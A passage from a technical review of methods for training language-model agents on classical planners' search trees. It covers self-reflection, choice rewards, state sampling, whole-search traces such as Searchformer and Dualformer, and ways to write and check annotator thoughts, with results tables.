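World modelling, which uses no written contrast, did about as well as self-reflection on these two tasks. Much of the benefit on them may therefore come from learning what actions do. Self-reflection did clearly better in ScienceWorld and TravelPlanner, so the explanations may matter more when a task requires longer reasoning.

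A model that sees outcomes while writing the thoughts can also include information the agent doesn't have yet. In one of the study's sample reflections, a customer-service agent is about to look up a customer by name and postcode, but its thought already contains the customer ID that the lookup will return. A student trained on this example would learn to make up IDs. A planner's examples could have the same problem if a thought mentioned that a box was empty before the agent opened it.

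### Rewarding the choice

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Critical Training* that self-reflection still trains a model to copy a fixed text. They instead show the model the expert's action and one alternative, in random order. The model reasons in its own words and receives a reward if it picks the expert's action. They then train the model by ordinary imitation, because a model trained only to choose between actions is not yet good at producing them.

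They also tested self-reflection as a baseline, on two newer models. The figures for ALFWorld and WebShop are success rates, and those for ScienceWorld are average scores out of 100:

| Training | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | WebShop, Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 | 62.6 |
| Self-reflection | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Choosing, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 | 74.5 |

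Self-reflection was barely better than imitation with Qwen and 20 points worse on ALFWorld with Olmo. The replication was inexact because the models were different and self-reflection apparently had only one alternative per state. Even so, the benefits of self-reflection look less reliable than the original study suggested.

Liu and colleagues had less trouble with DPO, which they used to prepare Qwen for imitation and reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, Qwen then reached 93.6%, compared with 94.3% without preparation and 96.2% after training on choices. On WebShop, it reached 41.4%, compared with 39.5% without preparation and 42.8% after training on choices. The collapse in the earlier study may therefore be due more to how its researchers applied DPO than to preference data itself.

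A planner would suit this kind of training well because it could use Q values to label any pair of actions, not only pairs that include the expert's choice, and nobody would need to write explanations. But hidden facts would still be a problem. At the start of the two-box world, the student would still get a reward for choosing to move rather than ask.

### Which states to include

A large search tree can yield more local-decision examples than anyone needs, so a researcher has to select states. Gupta and Li (2024), in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*, studied a related choice. They trained small language models to correct A*'s estimates of the cost-to-go, using only states on optimal paths, because labelling the others would have required a new search for each one. They then compared equal numbers of states from different parts of the paths:

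| Training states | Maze | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the path | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Middle third | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Last third | 1.21 | 3.03 |
| All three | 1.57 | 8.38 |

Each figure is the average ratio of the number of states ordinary A* expands to the number it expands with the learned heuristic. A figure above 1 means training reduced the search. The third of states near the goal was the most useful, but a mixture was much better than any third alone.

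Gupta and Li therefore sample from the whole path with a preference for its end. Their formula simplifies to

P(state) ∝ (L − g)^(−1/τ),

where L is the length of the path, g is the distance already covered, and a higher τ makes the sampling more even. With the same number of training states, this raised the ratio from 1.57 to 1.70 for mazes and from 8.38 to 10.21 for Sokoban.

Examples for an agent probably shouldn't follow the same rule. A* can return to a better branch after a bad early estimate, as Gupta and Li point out, but every step an agent takes in the wrong direction makes its run longer. In the two-box world, the four states on the path to the right box have costs-to-go of 4, 3, 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the rule would draw 48% of the examples from the last state, where the agent only has to take the key, and 12% from the first, where it has to decide whether to ask.

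Differences in Q may be a better guide. If all the actions at a state have nearly the same value, choosing between them hardly matters. States where a mistake greatly lowers the value should get more examples, especially if the student tends to make that mistake. The values should be based on the agent's belief, since the planner's own values would not show how important asking is.

### What a single decision leaves out

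In a fully visible world where every action has a positive cost, an agent that always takes the action with the lowest Q will follow an optimal plan. But Q reduces the rest of the plan to a number, so a student given "Moving right costs 4 and asking costs 5" isn't shown the opening and taking that make up part of those costs.

Comparing the states that immediately follow each action, as in self-reflection, can miss this too. After one step left or right in the two-box world, both boxes are still closed and the agent has learned nothing. The two states differ only in the agent's position, which doesn't show which step was better. To judge the steps, an annotator model would need the rest of the plan from each state.

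An example of a single decision can also leave out information from earlier steps that the agent needs. Annese and colleagues describe their local-decision examples as choices "given a single observation". Suppose the agent is at +1 and both boxes are closed. It should move left if it has been told that the key is on the left, move right if it has been told that the key is on the right, and ask if it hasn't asked yet. The current observation is the same in all three cases, so the example has to include what the agent learned earlier. Annese and colleagues report a small advantage for local-decision examples but conclude that structured examples may not be enough for strategies that unfold over several steps.

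Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*. In their experiments, as in the two-box world, DAgger did worse than plain copying when facts were hidden. In their method, the student acts first, and then an expert with full information finishes the task. The student learns the expert's whole continuation, given the history of its own attempts. If the student has already searched one place without success, every continuation that fits this history leads somewhere else, so the student learns to follow one guess through and to drop it when it fails.

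In one test, a robot arm with only a wrist camera had to find a peg and insert it into a hole. The student succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with about 90% for an expert that had full information.

In the two-box world, a student that learned this way would average 5.5 actions, no better than one that copies finished paths and recovers well. It still wouldn't learn to ask. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't teach a student to gather information through actions the expert never uses.

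## Keeping the whole search, failed branches included

A researcher can create a whole-search trace by writing out the entire search tree in order, as one text that ends with the plan, instead of cutting it into short examples. The student learns to produce the whole trace, so that at test time it explores, runs into dead ends and backtracks in its own output before it answers.

Lehnert and colleagues use a notation with two main words. "Create" means A* has generated a state and put it on the open list, and "close" means A* has picked the state to expand it. The two numbers after each state, marked with the letter c, are its g and h. The label −1L means the agent is at −1 and the left box is open, and +2R means the agent is at +2 and the right box is open. With duplicates left out, the search of the two-box world with h = 0 and the key on the right looks like this:

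```
create 0 c0 c0
close 0 c0 c0      create −1 c1 c0    create +1 c1 c0
close −1 c1 c0     create −1L c2 c0
close +1 c1 c0     create +2 c2 c0
close −1L c2 c0    create 0L c3 c0
close +2 c2 c0     create +2R c3 c0
close 0L c3 c0     create +1L c4 c0
close +2R c3 c0    create +1R c4 c0   create key c4 c0
close key c4 c0
plan 0 +1 +2 +2R key
```

The line breaks are only for readability, since the model gets a single long sequence. The sequence contains 18 create and close entries for a four-action plan. Three of the closed states (−1, −1L and 0L) belong to the failed branch, where the search opens the empty box and then continues. A goal-directed example would contain only the last line.

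### Searches and solutions as training text

Lehnert and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Some learned to write the trace followed by the plan, and others only the plan. The models that wrote traces did better, even though the traces made the maze outputs about ten times longer and so gave the models far more opportunities for error. With fixed tie-breaking, these models reproduced A*'s trace exactly for more than 90% of the test mazes. The plan-only models fell far behind when trained on 100,000 mazes or fewer.

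The results for Sokoban were closer:

| Parameters | Training text | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plans only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Traces and plans | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | The model's own shorter traces | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Plans only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Traces and plans | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plans only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

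To train Searchformer, the model in the third row, Lehnert and colleagues had the 45-million-parameter trace model generate 32 answers for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest answer that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original trace, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting data. After three rounds, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A* on the puzzles it solved optimally. Searchformer can skip states that A* has to expand, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

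The largest plan-only model solved slightly more puzzles than Searchformer, and the difference in optimal solutions is within the margin of error. So on Sokoban, the traces mainly allowed a much smaller model to do about as well.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, found a larger gap in Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract. The training traces recorded 500,000 searches by twelve simple strategies, and only 57% reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on all the traces, including the failed ones, solved 51.27% of new problems. The same model trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.73%.

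The model also had a harder task than the search programs that produced its training traces, because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, while the programs got the result of each operation from the computer. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace and solved slightly fewer problems than the search strategies did on average.

### Problems the teachers could not solve

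Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning. The resulting models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, though another of the twelve strategies might have solved many of these. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

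A planner usually has both the failed branches and a correct solution, and Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, combine them. They first gave a Countdown model the opening steps of a correct solution as a hint. It then solved 73% of the training problems with one of the three steps and 92% with two. But these texts differed from the searches the model would normally write, and Moon and colleagues feared that fine-tuning on them could damage its ability to search. They therefore put the correct steps inside failed searches:

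1. Take a search that has found the first part of the solution but missed the next step.
2. Replace one of the states it tried at that point with the correct next state.
3. Delete everything after that state and let the model continue the search.
4. Repeat until the text contains the whole solution or the model finds it by itself.

Fine-tuning on these texts improved accuracy by 13%, and reinforcement learning raised the gain to 20%. Reinforcement learning did not further improve models fine-tuned only on their own successes. The method should suit classical planners, since a planner's search tree already contains both the solution path and the failed branches next to it.

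### Leaving out parts of the trace

Much of a trace is bookkeeping that a student may not need. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, started from the same kind of A* traces and removed parts of them at random during training. There were four levels of removal, each including the ones before it:

- every "close" entry
- the cost numbers
- 30% of the "create" entries, chosen at random
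- the whole trace, leaving only the plan

Each time an example came up in training, the program chose a level or kept the trace complete, so the model saw the same search in several versions. At test time, the first word after the problem controls what the model does. If that word is "create", it writes a search, and if it is "plan", it gives the plan immediately. The model can also choose for itself. For mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the results were:

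| Model | Output | Found an optimal path | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans only | plan | 30.0% | none |
| Dualformer | plan | 80.0% | none |
| Trained on complete traces | trace and plan | 93.3% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer | trace and plan | 97.6% | 854 |
| Dualformer | its own choice | 96.6% | 617 |

A maze counts as a success in these figures if at least one of 64 answers was optimal, so the success rate would be lower with a single answer.

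As the first two rows show, Dualformer was far better at writing maze plans directly than a model trained only on plans, even though only about 5% of Dualformer's maze examples consisted of a plan alone. Practice at writing searches apparently helped the model even when it didn't write one. In Su and colleagues' Sokoban tests, Dualformer and Searchformer after three rounds both found optimal plans for 94.5% of the puzzles, but Dualformer's traces were less than half as long.

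Dualformer had not learned a general search method, however. Su and colleagues trained one version on 20-by-20 mazes with walls filling 30–50% of the space. It solved all the test mazes in that range but none with 10% or 20% walls, which should be easier. They suspect that the descriptions of these mazes were too short, since fewer walls take fewer words to describe.

### Marking where the search goes back to

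When a search leaves a dead end, its next line continues from some earlier state, and the text may not make clear which one. To test how much this matters, Kang and colleagues wrote the same best-first searches in two formats. In one, each line contains an action and the state it leads to. In the other, every state also has a number, and each line begins with the number of the state it continues from. This number is a parent pointer, like the ones A* keeps in memory.

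Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on each format and then used reinforcement learning to make its searches shorter. The reward was 0 if the trace broke the rules of the task or the plan was wrong. Otherwise it was

R = 1 − 0.005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …),

with one term in the brackets for each expansion. Ten expansions reduce the reward by about 0.05 and fifty by about 0.20. The reduction can never exceed 0.5, so a long search that succeeds always earns more than one that fails. Simpler penalties made training unstable.

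They compared the models with an external search program. It used the same language model only as a heuristic, to score one possible action at a time from the current state and the goal, and it computed the resulting states itself. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of expansions:

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no pointers | 90.0%, 9.1 | 90.6%, 15.4 | 74.8%, 68.2 |
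| Fine-tuning, pointers | 89.6%, 9.1 | 95.2%, 15.6 | 85.6%, 73.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no pointers | 97.3%, 8.3 | 94.9%, 14.8 | 85.9%, 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, pointers | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 14.3 | 89.6%, 52.8 |
| External search, learned heuristic | 99.8%, 8.6 | 100%, 17.0 | 99.1%, 64.1 |

A model that writes out its search can draw on all its earlier attempts, while the heuristic evaluates only one state and action at a time. Without pointers, this advantage made little difference. The model used slightly fewer expansions than the external search but succeeded less often in all three domains. With pointers and reinforcement learning, it matched the external search in two domains and used fewer expansions in all three.

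In Sokoban, the model with pointers still solved fewer puzzles, probably because it sometimes got the result of a move wrong. When Kang and colleagues prevented it from writing impossible moves, its success rate rose to 98.9%, with 54.7 expansions. This check requires pointers, because a program can't tell whether a move is possible without knowing which state it starts from.

Many of the failures were not failures to find the goal. The search had found a route, but the model then copied the wrong steps into its plan. In Sokoban after reinforcement learning, this explained 71% of failures without pointers and 45% with them. Combining these shares with the success rates, the searches without pointers found a route in about 96% of puzzles, and those with pointers in about 94%. So the higher success rate with pointers seems to come from reading out the plan correctly rather than from finding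 the goal more often. (The comparison slightly favours searches without pointers, because Kang and colleagues counted any route that they could piece together from the visited states.)

If the trace has pointers, a short program can follow them back from the goal, as a planner does, so the model doesn't have to write the plan. This should fix most of the remaining copying errors.

### Turning a search tree into ordinary prose

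Create and close entries are far from the way a language model normally reasons. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, converted search trees into ordinary mathematical prose. Their trees came from Monte Carlo tree search instead of a classical planner. In this method, a language model proposes possible next steps in a solution, and the search scores each step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. The conversion works as follows:

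1. Choose a correct solution from the tree and up to two paths that end in different wrong answers.
2. Write out a wrong path to its end, return to the last step it shares with the correct one, and continue from there.
3. Have a language model rewrite the steps as prose. At each return, insert a fixed expression of doubt and a sentence about which step to go back to.

Kim and colleagues also inserted the expression of doubt after some correct steps and followed it with a statement that the solution seems right so far. Otherwise the student could have learned that doubt always means an error.

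They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, on 36,100 of these solutions and then used reinforcement learning. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal number of solutions from the same trees without any backtracking. The scores on three sets of competition-style mathematics problems were:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
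| Fine-tuning, direct solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tuning, with backtracking | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, direct solutions | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with backtracking | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

The full method gained 16.0, 26.9 and 20.0 points over the original model, but the control gained 14.0, 23.0 and 17.1. Backtracking therefore accounts for only 2 to 4 points of the final improvement. After fine-tuning alone, the model that had learned to backtrack scored lower than the control on AIME, although that test has only 30 problems.

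Kim and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.8 on all three tests between how often the model backtracked at different points in reinforcement learning and how well it scored. Both increased as training went on, so the correlation is weak evidence that backtracking caused the improvement, and the control is more informative.

### When teaching a model to backtrack hurts

Backtracking takes up tokens that a model could instead use to try several separate answers. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches with the same amount of computation. One model learned from complete depth-first searches and wrote one long search per problem. The other learned only the correct paths from those searches, wrote many short answers, and succeeded if any of them was right. The model with many short answers did better in Countdown at every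 compute budget, but the backtracking model did better in Sudoku.

The Countdown results of Qin and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies made different comparisons. Gandhi and colleagues compared single answers, while Qin and colleagues let the direct model make as many attempts as it could with the compute used for one long search. A long text also takes more compute than several short ones with the same total length, because the compute for a language model's attention grows with the square of the length. Making many attempts requires a way to tell which answer is right, which is trivial in Countdown and easy for a plan when there is a formal model to check it against.

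Qin and colleagues identify two ways in which the traces limited the backtracking model. First, the model copied the mistakes of the depth-first search that produced them. On problems where the search had made many mistakes, the model tended to make many too, while the direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't improve its results in Countdown. It was already close to the limit set by the search, which solved only 57% of the problems. In Sudoku, where the corresponding search solved 98%, larger models did better.

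The second is that the traces spelled out too much. When Qin and colleagues removed one search step that the model could work out without writing it down, its results became about as good as the direct model's. This agrees with what Su and colleagues found when they removed parts of A* traces.

How much backtracking helps also depends on the depth of the search tree. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. A direct answer to the Sudoku has to get every cell right, so going back a few steps works better than starting again from scratch. Annese and colleagues' household tasks are shallow, with solutions of one to three actions, so teaching a student to backtrack may help little there.

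After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown problems with its longest searches. That was more than its teacher solved, and about as many as the direct model had solved before reinforcement learning. The direct model became much better at its first attempt, solving just over 40%, but its answers became so similar that further attempts helped little. Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since backtracking was ahead on all three tests only after reinforcement learning. Teaching a model to backtrack may therefore be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than on its own.

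A model that imitates a whole trace also learns to make the mistakes in it, because it is trained to predict the wrong steps too. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) avoids this by training the model to write the correct steps and recognize when to go back, but not to predict the wrong action. With a planner's log, it's easy to leave such actions out of the imitation loss because it's clear which states are off the solution path. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, trained on every token, including the wrong steps.

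### Whether an agent can use a whole search

The most obvious problem for someone training an agent is length. Lehnert and colleagues warn that traces may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Gandhi and colleagues report that Countdown traces mostly fit into 4,096 tokens with four numbers but can reach 60,000 with five.

A better heuristic doesn't always solve this. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026), which puts A* searches for logical proofs into words, measures efficiency by pops, the states the search takes off the open list, and pushes, the states it puts on. A* is designed to keep pops low, but the length of the text depends more on pushes. If an agent in a kitchen has 50 possible actions at every step, even a search that goes straight to the goal in ten steps can generate 500 states. A trace could leave out most of them, but it would then lose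 most of the alternatives the planner rejected.

Another problem is that an agent often can't go back to an earlier state as a search can. In the trace of the two-box world, A* closes state −1L and then state +2. An agent that had actually opened the left box would be three steps away from +2 and couldn't close the box again. It could walk to +2 and open the other box, but the left box would still be open, so it wouldn't be in the same state as in the trace. The difference is harmless here, but where actions are hard to undo, the agent has to finish searching in its thoughts before it acts.

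That requires the agent to work out the result of each action without taking it. In Countdown it can do the arithmetic, and in a maze it can read the walls from the prompt. All the experiments in this section used tasks like these, where the model had all the information it needed from the start. An agent in the two-box world doesn't, because it can't work out what is in a closed box just by thinking.

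Suppose a student learns from equal numbers of traces with the key on the left and on the right. When it writes that it opens the left box, it can do no better than to report finding the key half of the time. This guess looks like an observation in the text, and the rest of the trace and the plan follow from it. If the student carries out the plan and recovers well when the box is empty, it needs 5.5 actions on average. A student that flips a coin at the start needs the same number, so writing out the search didn't help.

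Tracing a search over beliefs instead of states would avoid this problem, because the trace would have to cover both outcomes of opening the box. It could also include asking, and so show why asking first is better, but it would be even longer. A compromise would be to write out the search only for parts of a task that the agent can simulate, such as a route through a building it has a map of, and to use short examples where it has to look or ask.

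## Writing the thoughts

Examples taken from a search tree contain only states and actions. To make them usable for a ReAct-style agent, an annotator model writes a thought before each action. The student model trained on these examples learns to write similar thoughts, so it can also learn the annotator's mistakes.

### The three annotator prompts

Annese and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the annotator. They gave it the actions, the agent's current state, the items the agent could see and the objective of the task, with a different prompt for each kind of example:

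| Kind of example | What the prompt described | What o3-mini had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | the actions up to the goal | the agent's reasoning at each step, and how each action contributed to the goal |
| Information-seeking | the actions up to an informative state | the agent's reasoning at each step, and how each action led to new information |
| Local-decision | the agent's last action, the possible actions and the correct one | why the agent chose that action over the others |

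For goal-directed and information-seeking examples, Annese and colleagues instructed o3-mini to "reconstruct the agent's reasoning step by step". But Fast Downward had only computed costs and picked the state with the lowest f, so there was no such reasoning to reconstruct. They wanted the thoughts to include things like noticing that an object is out of sight, guessing where it might be, and deciding to ask because a request is ambiguous. They acknowledge that the PDDL domain doesn't explicitly model these elements, so o3-mini had to supply them.

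The inputs Annese and colleagues list don't include the planner's costs or the outcomes of the rejected actions, so for a local-decision example, o3-mini had to explain why one action was better than the others without this information. A similar lack of evidence made written explanations harmful in Zhang and colleagues' early-experience experiments. Annese and colleagues suggest that their examples may have failed to help partly because a list of actions doesn't explicitly show the reasoning about costs.

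The annotator also received the whole sequence at once, so it had already seen the last action when it wrote the first thought. In the two-box world, the sequence "move right, move right, open, take" reveals the key's location even if the researcher has removed that location from every state.

The student was also o3-mini, so the thoughts could give it little new information beyond what the annotator had inferred from the planner's choices.

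### Reasons written after the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, call it rationalization when a model writes a reason for an answer it has been given. They used it to create training data for a 6-billion-parameter model:

1. Have the model answer each question, with its reasoning first. Keep the reasoning if the answer is correct.
2. If the answer is wrong, give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there.
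3. Delete the hints, and fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
4. Repeat with the fine-tuned model.

One common-sense question is where people put their grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, a suitable rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. On this set of questions, the method reached 72.5% accuracy, 12.5 points more than fine-tuning the same model to answer directly.

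Deleting the hint does little harm here because a reader could have found the same reasoning without it. But for the first move in the two-box world, nothing the agent can see implies that it should go right, so any rationale for going right must rely on the hidden fact or an invented reason. Zelikman and colleagues also rationalized only the answers the model got wrong, whereas Annese and colleagues had o3-mini rationalize every action.

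Researchers who train agents to operate computers and phones often add thoughts to existing action sequences, because recordings of clicks and typing rarely include reasons. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the thought behind each recorded human action. It gets the task, the current screenshot and action, and the earlier actions with the thoughts it wrote for them. It doesn't get the later actions, so its thoughts can't refer to them. The person presumably had a reason for each action, which the model can try to reconstruct.

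*UI-TARS* (2025) uses a similar procedure but warns that a thought written this way may fit the action only by coincidence. Its remedy is to have a model write several thoughts, each with an action, without seeing the recorded action, and to keep a thought that leads to the recorded action. In the two-box world, such a model might write "I don't know where the key is, so I'll try the right box first". This thought reflects what the agent knows, and it matches the planner's action when the key is on the right. But going right is the worst first move for an agent that doesn't know where the key is, so the remedy improves the thought but not the decision.

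Other projects check the thoughts after writing them. In *OpenCUA* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the reasoning between the observation and the recorded action, then checks it in a separate role. *OpenCUA* also keeps some wrong or redundant steps to teach the student model to notice and correct errors. A planner could supply such steps from the side branches of its search tree.

The annotator in *GUI-Libra* (2026) may choose a different action from the recorded one if it has a good enough reason. Two filters then check for mismatches. The first has another model predict the action ten times and discards the step if fewer than three predictions match. The second has a model locate the screen element the annotator described and keeps the step only if the recorded click falls inside it. About 81,000 of 170,000 steps remained.

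The prediction filter would give mixed results on a planner's examples. If the predicting model picked a direction at random in the two-box world, it would match the planner's first move about half the time, and the filter would keep the example in those cases. If the model always asked first, which is the better choice, it would never match, and the filter would remove the example. But the filter would also remove good actions that the model failed to predict, and finding such actions is a major reason to use a planner.

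An annotator can also fake doubt. *ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025) prompts a model to imitate a thinker's inner monologue "while naturally steering toward the given answer", with initial confusion, self-correction and suitable hesitation. A student model trained on such text could learn to hesitate whether or not it has a reason to be unsure.

### Templates, free text and checked text

Writing thoughts from fixed templates avoids invented reasons. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, did this in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and keys. A hand-coded program solves the tasks, and fixed rules translate its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". This produced a million sequences of thoughts and actions in which the thoughts described what the program was doing, apart from some deliberately added noise. An agent trained on both thoughts and actions learned faster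 and performed better than one trained only on the actions. It also beat a control with nearly the same network but no training on the thoughts. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the benefit may not carry over to large language models.

For A*, a template could produce this thought at the start of the two-box world: "Moving right has an estimated total cost of 4 and moving left has 6, so I move right." This accurately explains why A* expanded one state before the other. But those costs apply only if the key is on the right, so they reveal the key's hidden location. If the template instead uses costs computed from the agent's belief, the thought becomes "Asking costs 4.5 on average, trying the left box 5 and going right 5.5, so I ask."

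Templates can express less than free text. Zelikman and colleagues point out that templates work only when someone already knows a general solution or can write reasonable rules. For example, a template filled from the log can't include the fact that mugs are usually in the kitchen unless someone has put that fact into the planner's world. A language model can generate such facts without that step, but it can just as easily generate false ones.

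A compromise is to let the annotator write freely and have a program check the result. Programs are bad at judging ordinary prose, so the annotator should also list its claims in a fixed form, such as `in(key, right)` or `cost(ask) = 5`. The second filter in *GUI-Libra* works similarly, because the annotator names the target of each action in a separate field. The prose could still contain claims missing from the list, so it would be safer to have the program first select facts that pass the checks and the annotator only put them into sentences.

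### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example from the two-box world | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a hidden fact | "The key is in the right box, so I go right." | Compare the claim with what the agent has observed |
| Invented reason | "I'll ask when I get to the box, because the answer will be more useful there." | Compare the costs of the options |
| False claim about an alternative | "If I open the left box first, I won't be able to reach the right one." | Replay the alternative in the simulator |
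| Unfounded certainty | "The left box is closer, so the key must be in it." | Compare the claim with the agent's belief |

**Hidden facts.** The program should list the worlds that fit everything the agent has observed so far, and accept a claim only if it is true in all of them. Suppose a key is in one of two boxes, and the claim is that it is in the right one. At the start there are two possible worlds, and the claim is true in only one, so the program rejects it. After the agent finds the left box empty, only one world remains, and the program accepts the claim. Searching the agent's observations for the claimed fact would be too strict, because it would reject this claim until the agent had seen the key.

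A thought can also leak a fact without stating it, as in "the right side looks more promising". To detect this, the program can compare examples in which the agent has observed the same things but the key is in different places. If the annotator always finds the key's side more promising, the hidden fact is influencing the thoughts. Rewriting the thoughts won't help if the actions also differ, because the agent has no legitimate reason for either action. The researcher then has to replace the action or drop the example.

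The example in the table comes from the version of the world in which the agent must know where the key is before it can open a box. In that version, asking early and asking late are equally good in the planner's model, so the planner used a tie-breaking rule. Any reason for asking late is therefore invented, and the one in the example is also bad advice. When options tie, the researcher should either write in the thought that they are equally good in the planner's model or leave the example out.

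Comparing the costs of actions requires a new search from each resulting state off the solution path, because the log has only a lower bound on the cost-to-go there. A difference in cost also doesn't confirm the stated reason. Going right could have a lower cost even if "I go right because the left side is dusty" gives the wrong reason. A strict program would accept only reasons made up of preconditions, effects and costs, but it would also reject some sensible remarks.

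**False claims about alternatives.** Replaying the action shows whether it is possible and what it leads to. In the example, the agent can open the left box, walk to the right one and take the key in 7 actions, or go directly to the right box and take the key in 4. The accurate objection to opening the left box first, in the planner's world, is therefore that it adds three actions.

If the alternative is impossible, VAL, a standard program for checking PDDL plans, can identify the precondition that failed. It also detects invalid parameters and unmet goals. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) uses a fixed sentence to give the number of the failed step and a language model to translate the unmet preconditions from PDDL into English. An annotator could receive the same kind of message before explaining why the agent can't take the key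 from a closed box.

To catch unfounded certainty, the annotator can attach a probability to each claim, which the program compares with the agent's belief. At the start, any probability other than 1/2 that the key is in the left box is wrong. Words are harder to check, but a researcher could allow "must" only at a probability of 1 and "probably" only above 1/2. The check should also catch false doubt, such as an agent thinking "maybe the key is on the right" after finding the left box empty, when it should be certain.

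A thought that passes these checks is true and usable by the agent, but the checks don't test whether the trained student chooses its actions for the reasons it writes.

### Forcing the rejected action

Planning researchers can produce reasons for rejecting an alternative without a language model. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first had 15 people ask questions about plans in three scenarios. About 90% of the 168 questions had the form "Why A rather than B?", sometimes with B left unstated. To answer such a question about one state, their method works as follows:

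1. Follow the original plan up to that state.
2. Take action B instead of A.
3. Use the resulting state as a new initial state, and plan from there to the original goal.
4. Join the parts into one plan, and check it with VAL.
5. Compare it with the original plan.

In their example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between shelves. Tom sets up a shelf, and a user asks why he doesn't load the pallet next to him instead. If the planner forces Tom to load it, both robots are holding pallets and no shelf is ready. A robot can't unload until a shelf is set up, and it can't set one up while carrying a pallet, so the goal can't be reached. An annotator that sees only the names of the two actions would be unlikely to work this out.

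The same method works after the two-box agent has found the left box empty. If the agent has to ask first, the new plan is the old plan with a question added at the start. The annotator can then write two sentences that both pass the checks: "The left box is empty, so the key must be in the right one. Asking would use an extra action, and I would learn nothing new."

Running a new search for each rejected action shows the annotator how the rest of the plan changes, which a comparison of action values does not, but the extra searches add computation.

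Sometimes the new plan includes the forced action but does not use it. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up an extra shelf, he did so and then continued much as before. For questions about adding an action, they therefore designed a stricter version in which the action must contribute to a goal through a chain of effects. The resulting plan took 29.0 time units instead of 23.0. The simpler version may be enough for an agent's thoughts, since it is useful to know that an action would be wasted.

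Krarup and colleagues note that their explanations can't answer questions about the planning process itself, because the method works with any planner. It explains why one plan is better than another, which is probably more useful to a student than knowing why the search looked at one state before another. But the explanation is based on a single task file. When the key is on the right, forcing the agent to go left at the start raises the plan's cost from 4 to 6, and a thought based on this comparison would leak the key's location. To avoid this, the researcher has to compare plans made for the agent's belief, or use the comparison only if it holds in every world the agent still considers possible.

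### Checking every step with VAL

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* presents PDDL-Instruct, a method that uses the checker during training. In the first phase, a model trains on correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why they work or fail. The incorrect plans include actions whose preconditions aren't met, apply effects wrongly, change facts that should stay the same, or fail to reach the goal.

In the second phase, the model writes its own plan as a chain of states and actions, giving the state before and after each action. VAL checks each transition. The feedback is either "valid" or "invalid", or a detailed message about which precondition failed or which effect was wrong. The model trains first on the individual steps with their feedback, then on the complete plans. This loop runs up to 10 or 15 times.

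The researchers tested the method on 100 tasks in each of three domains. Blocksworld is about stacking blocks, Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its names disguised, and Logistics is about delivering packages. The figures are the percentages of tasks for which Llama-3-8B wrote a valid plan, with a limit of 15 rounds wherever there was feedback:

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
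|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both phases, valid/invalid feedback | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94 | 64 | 79 |

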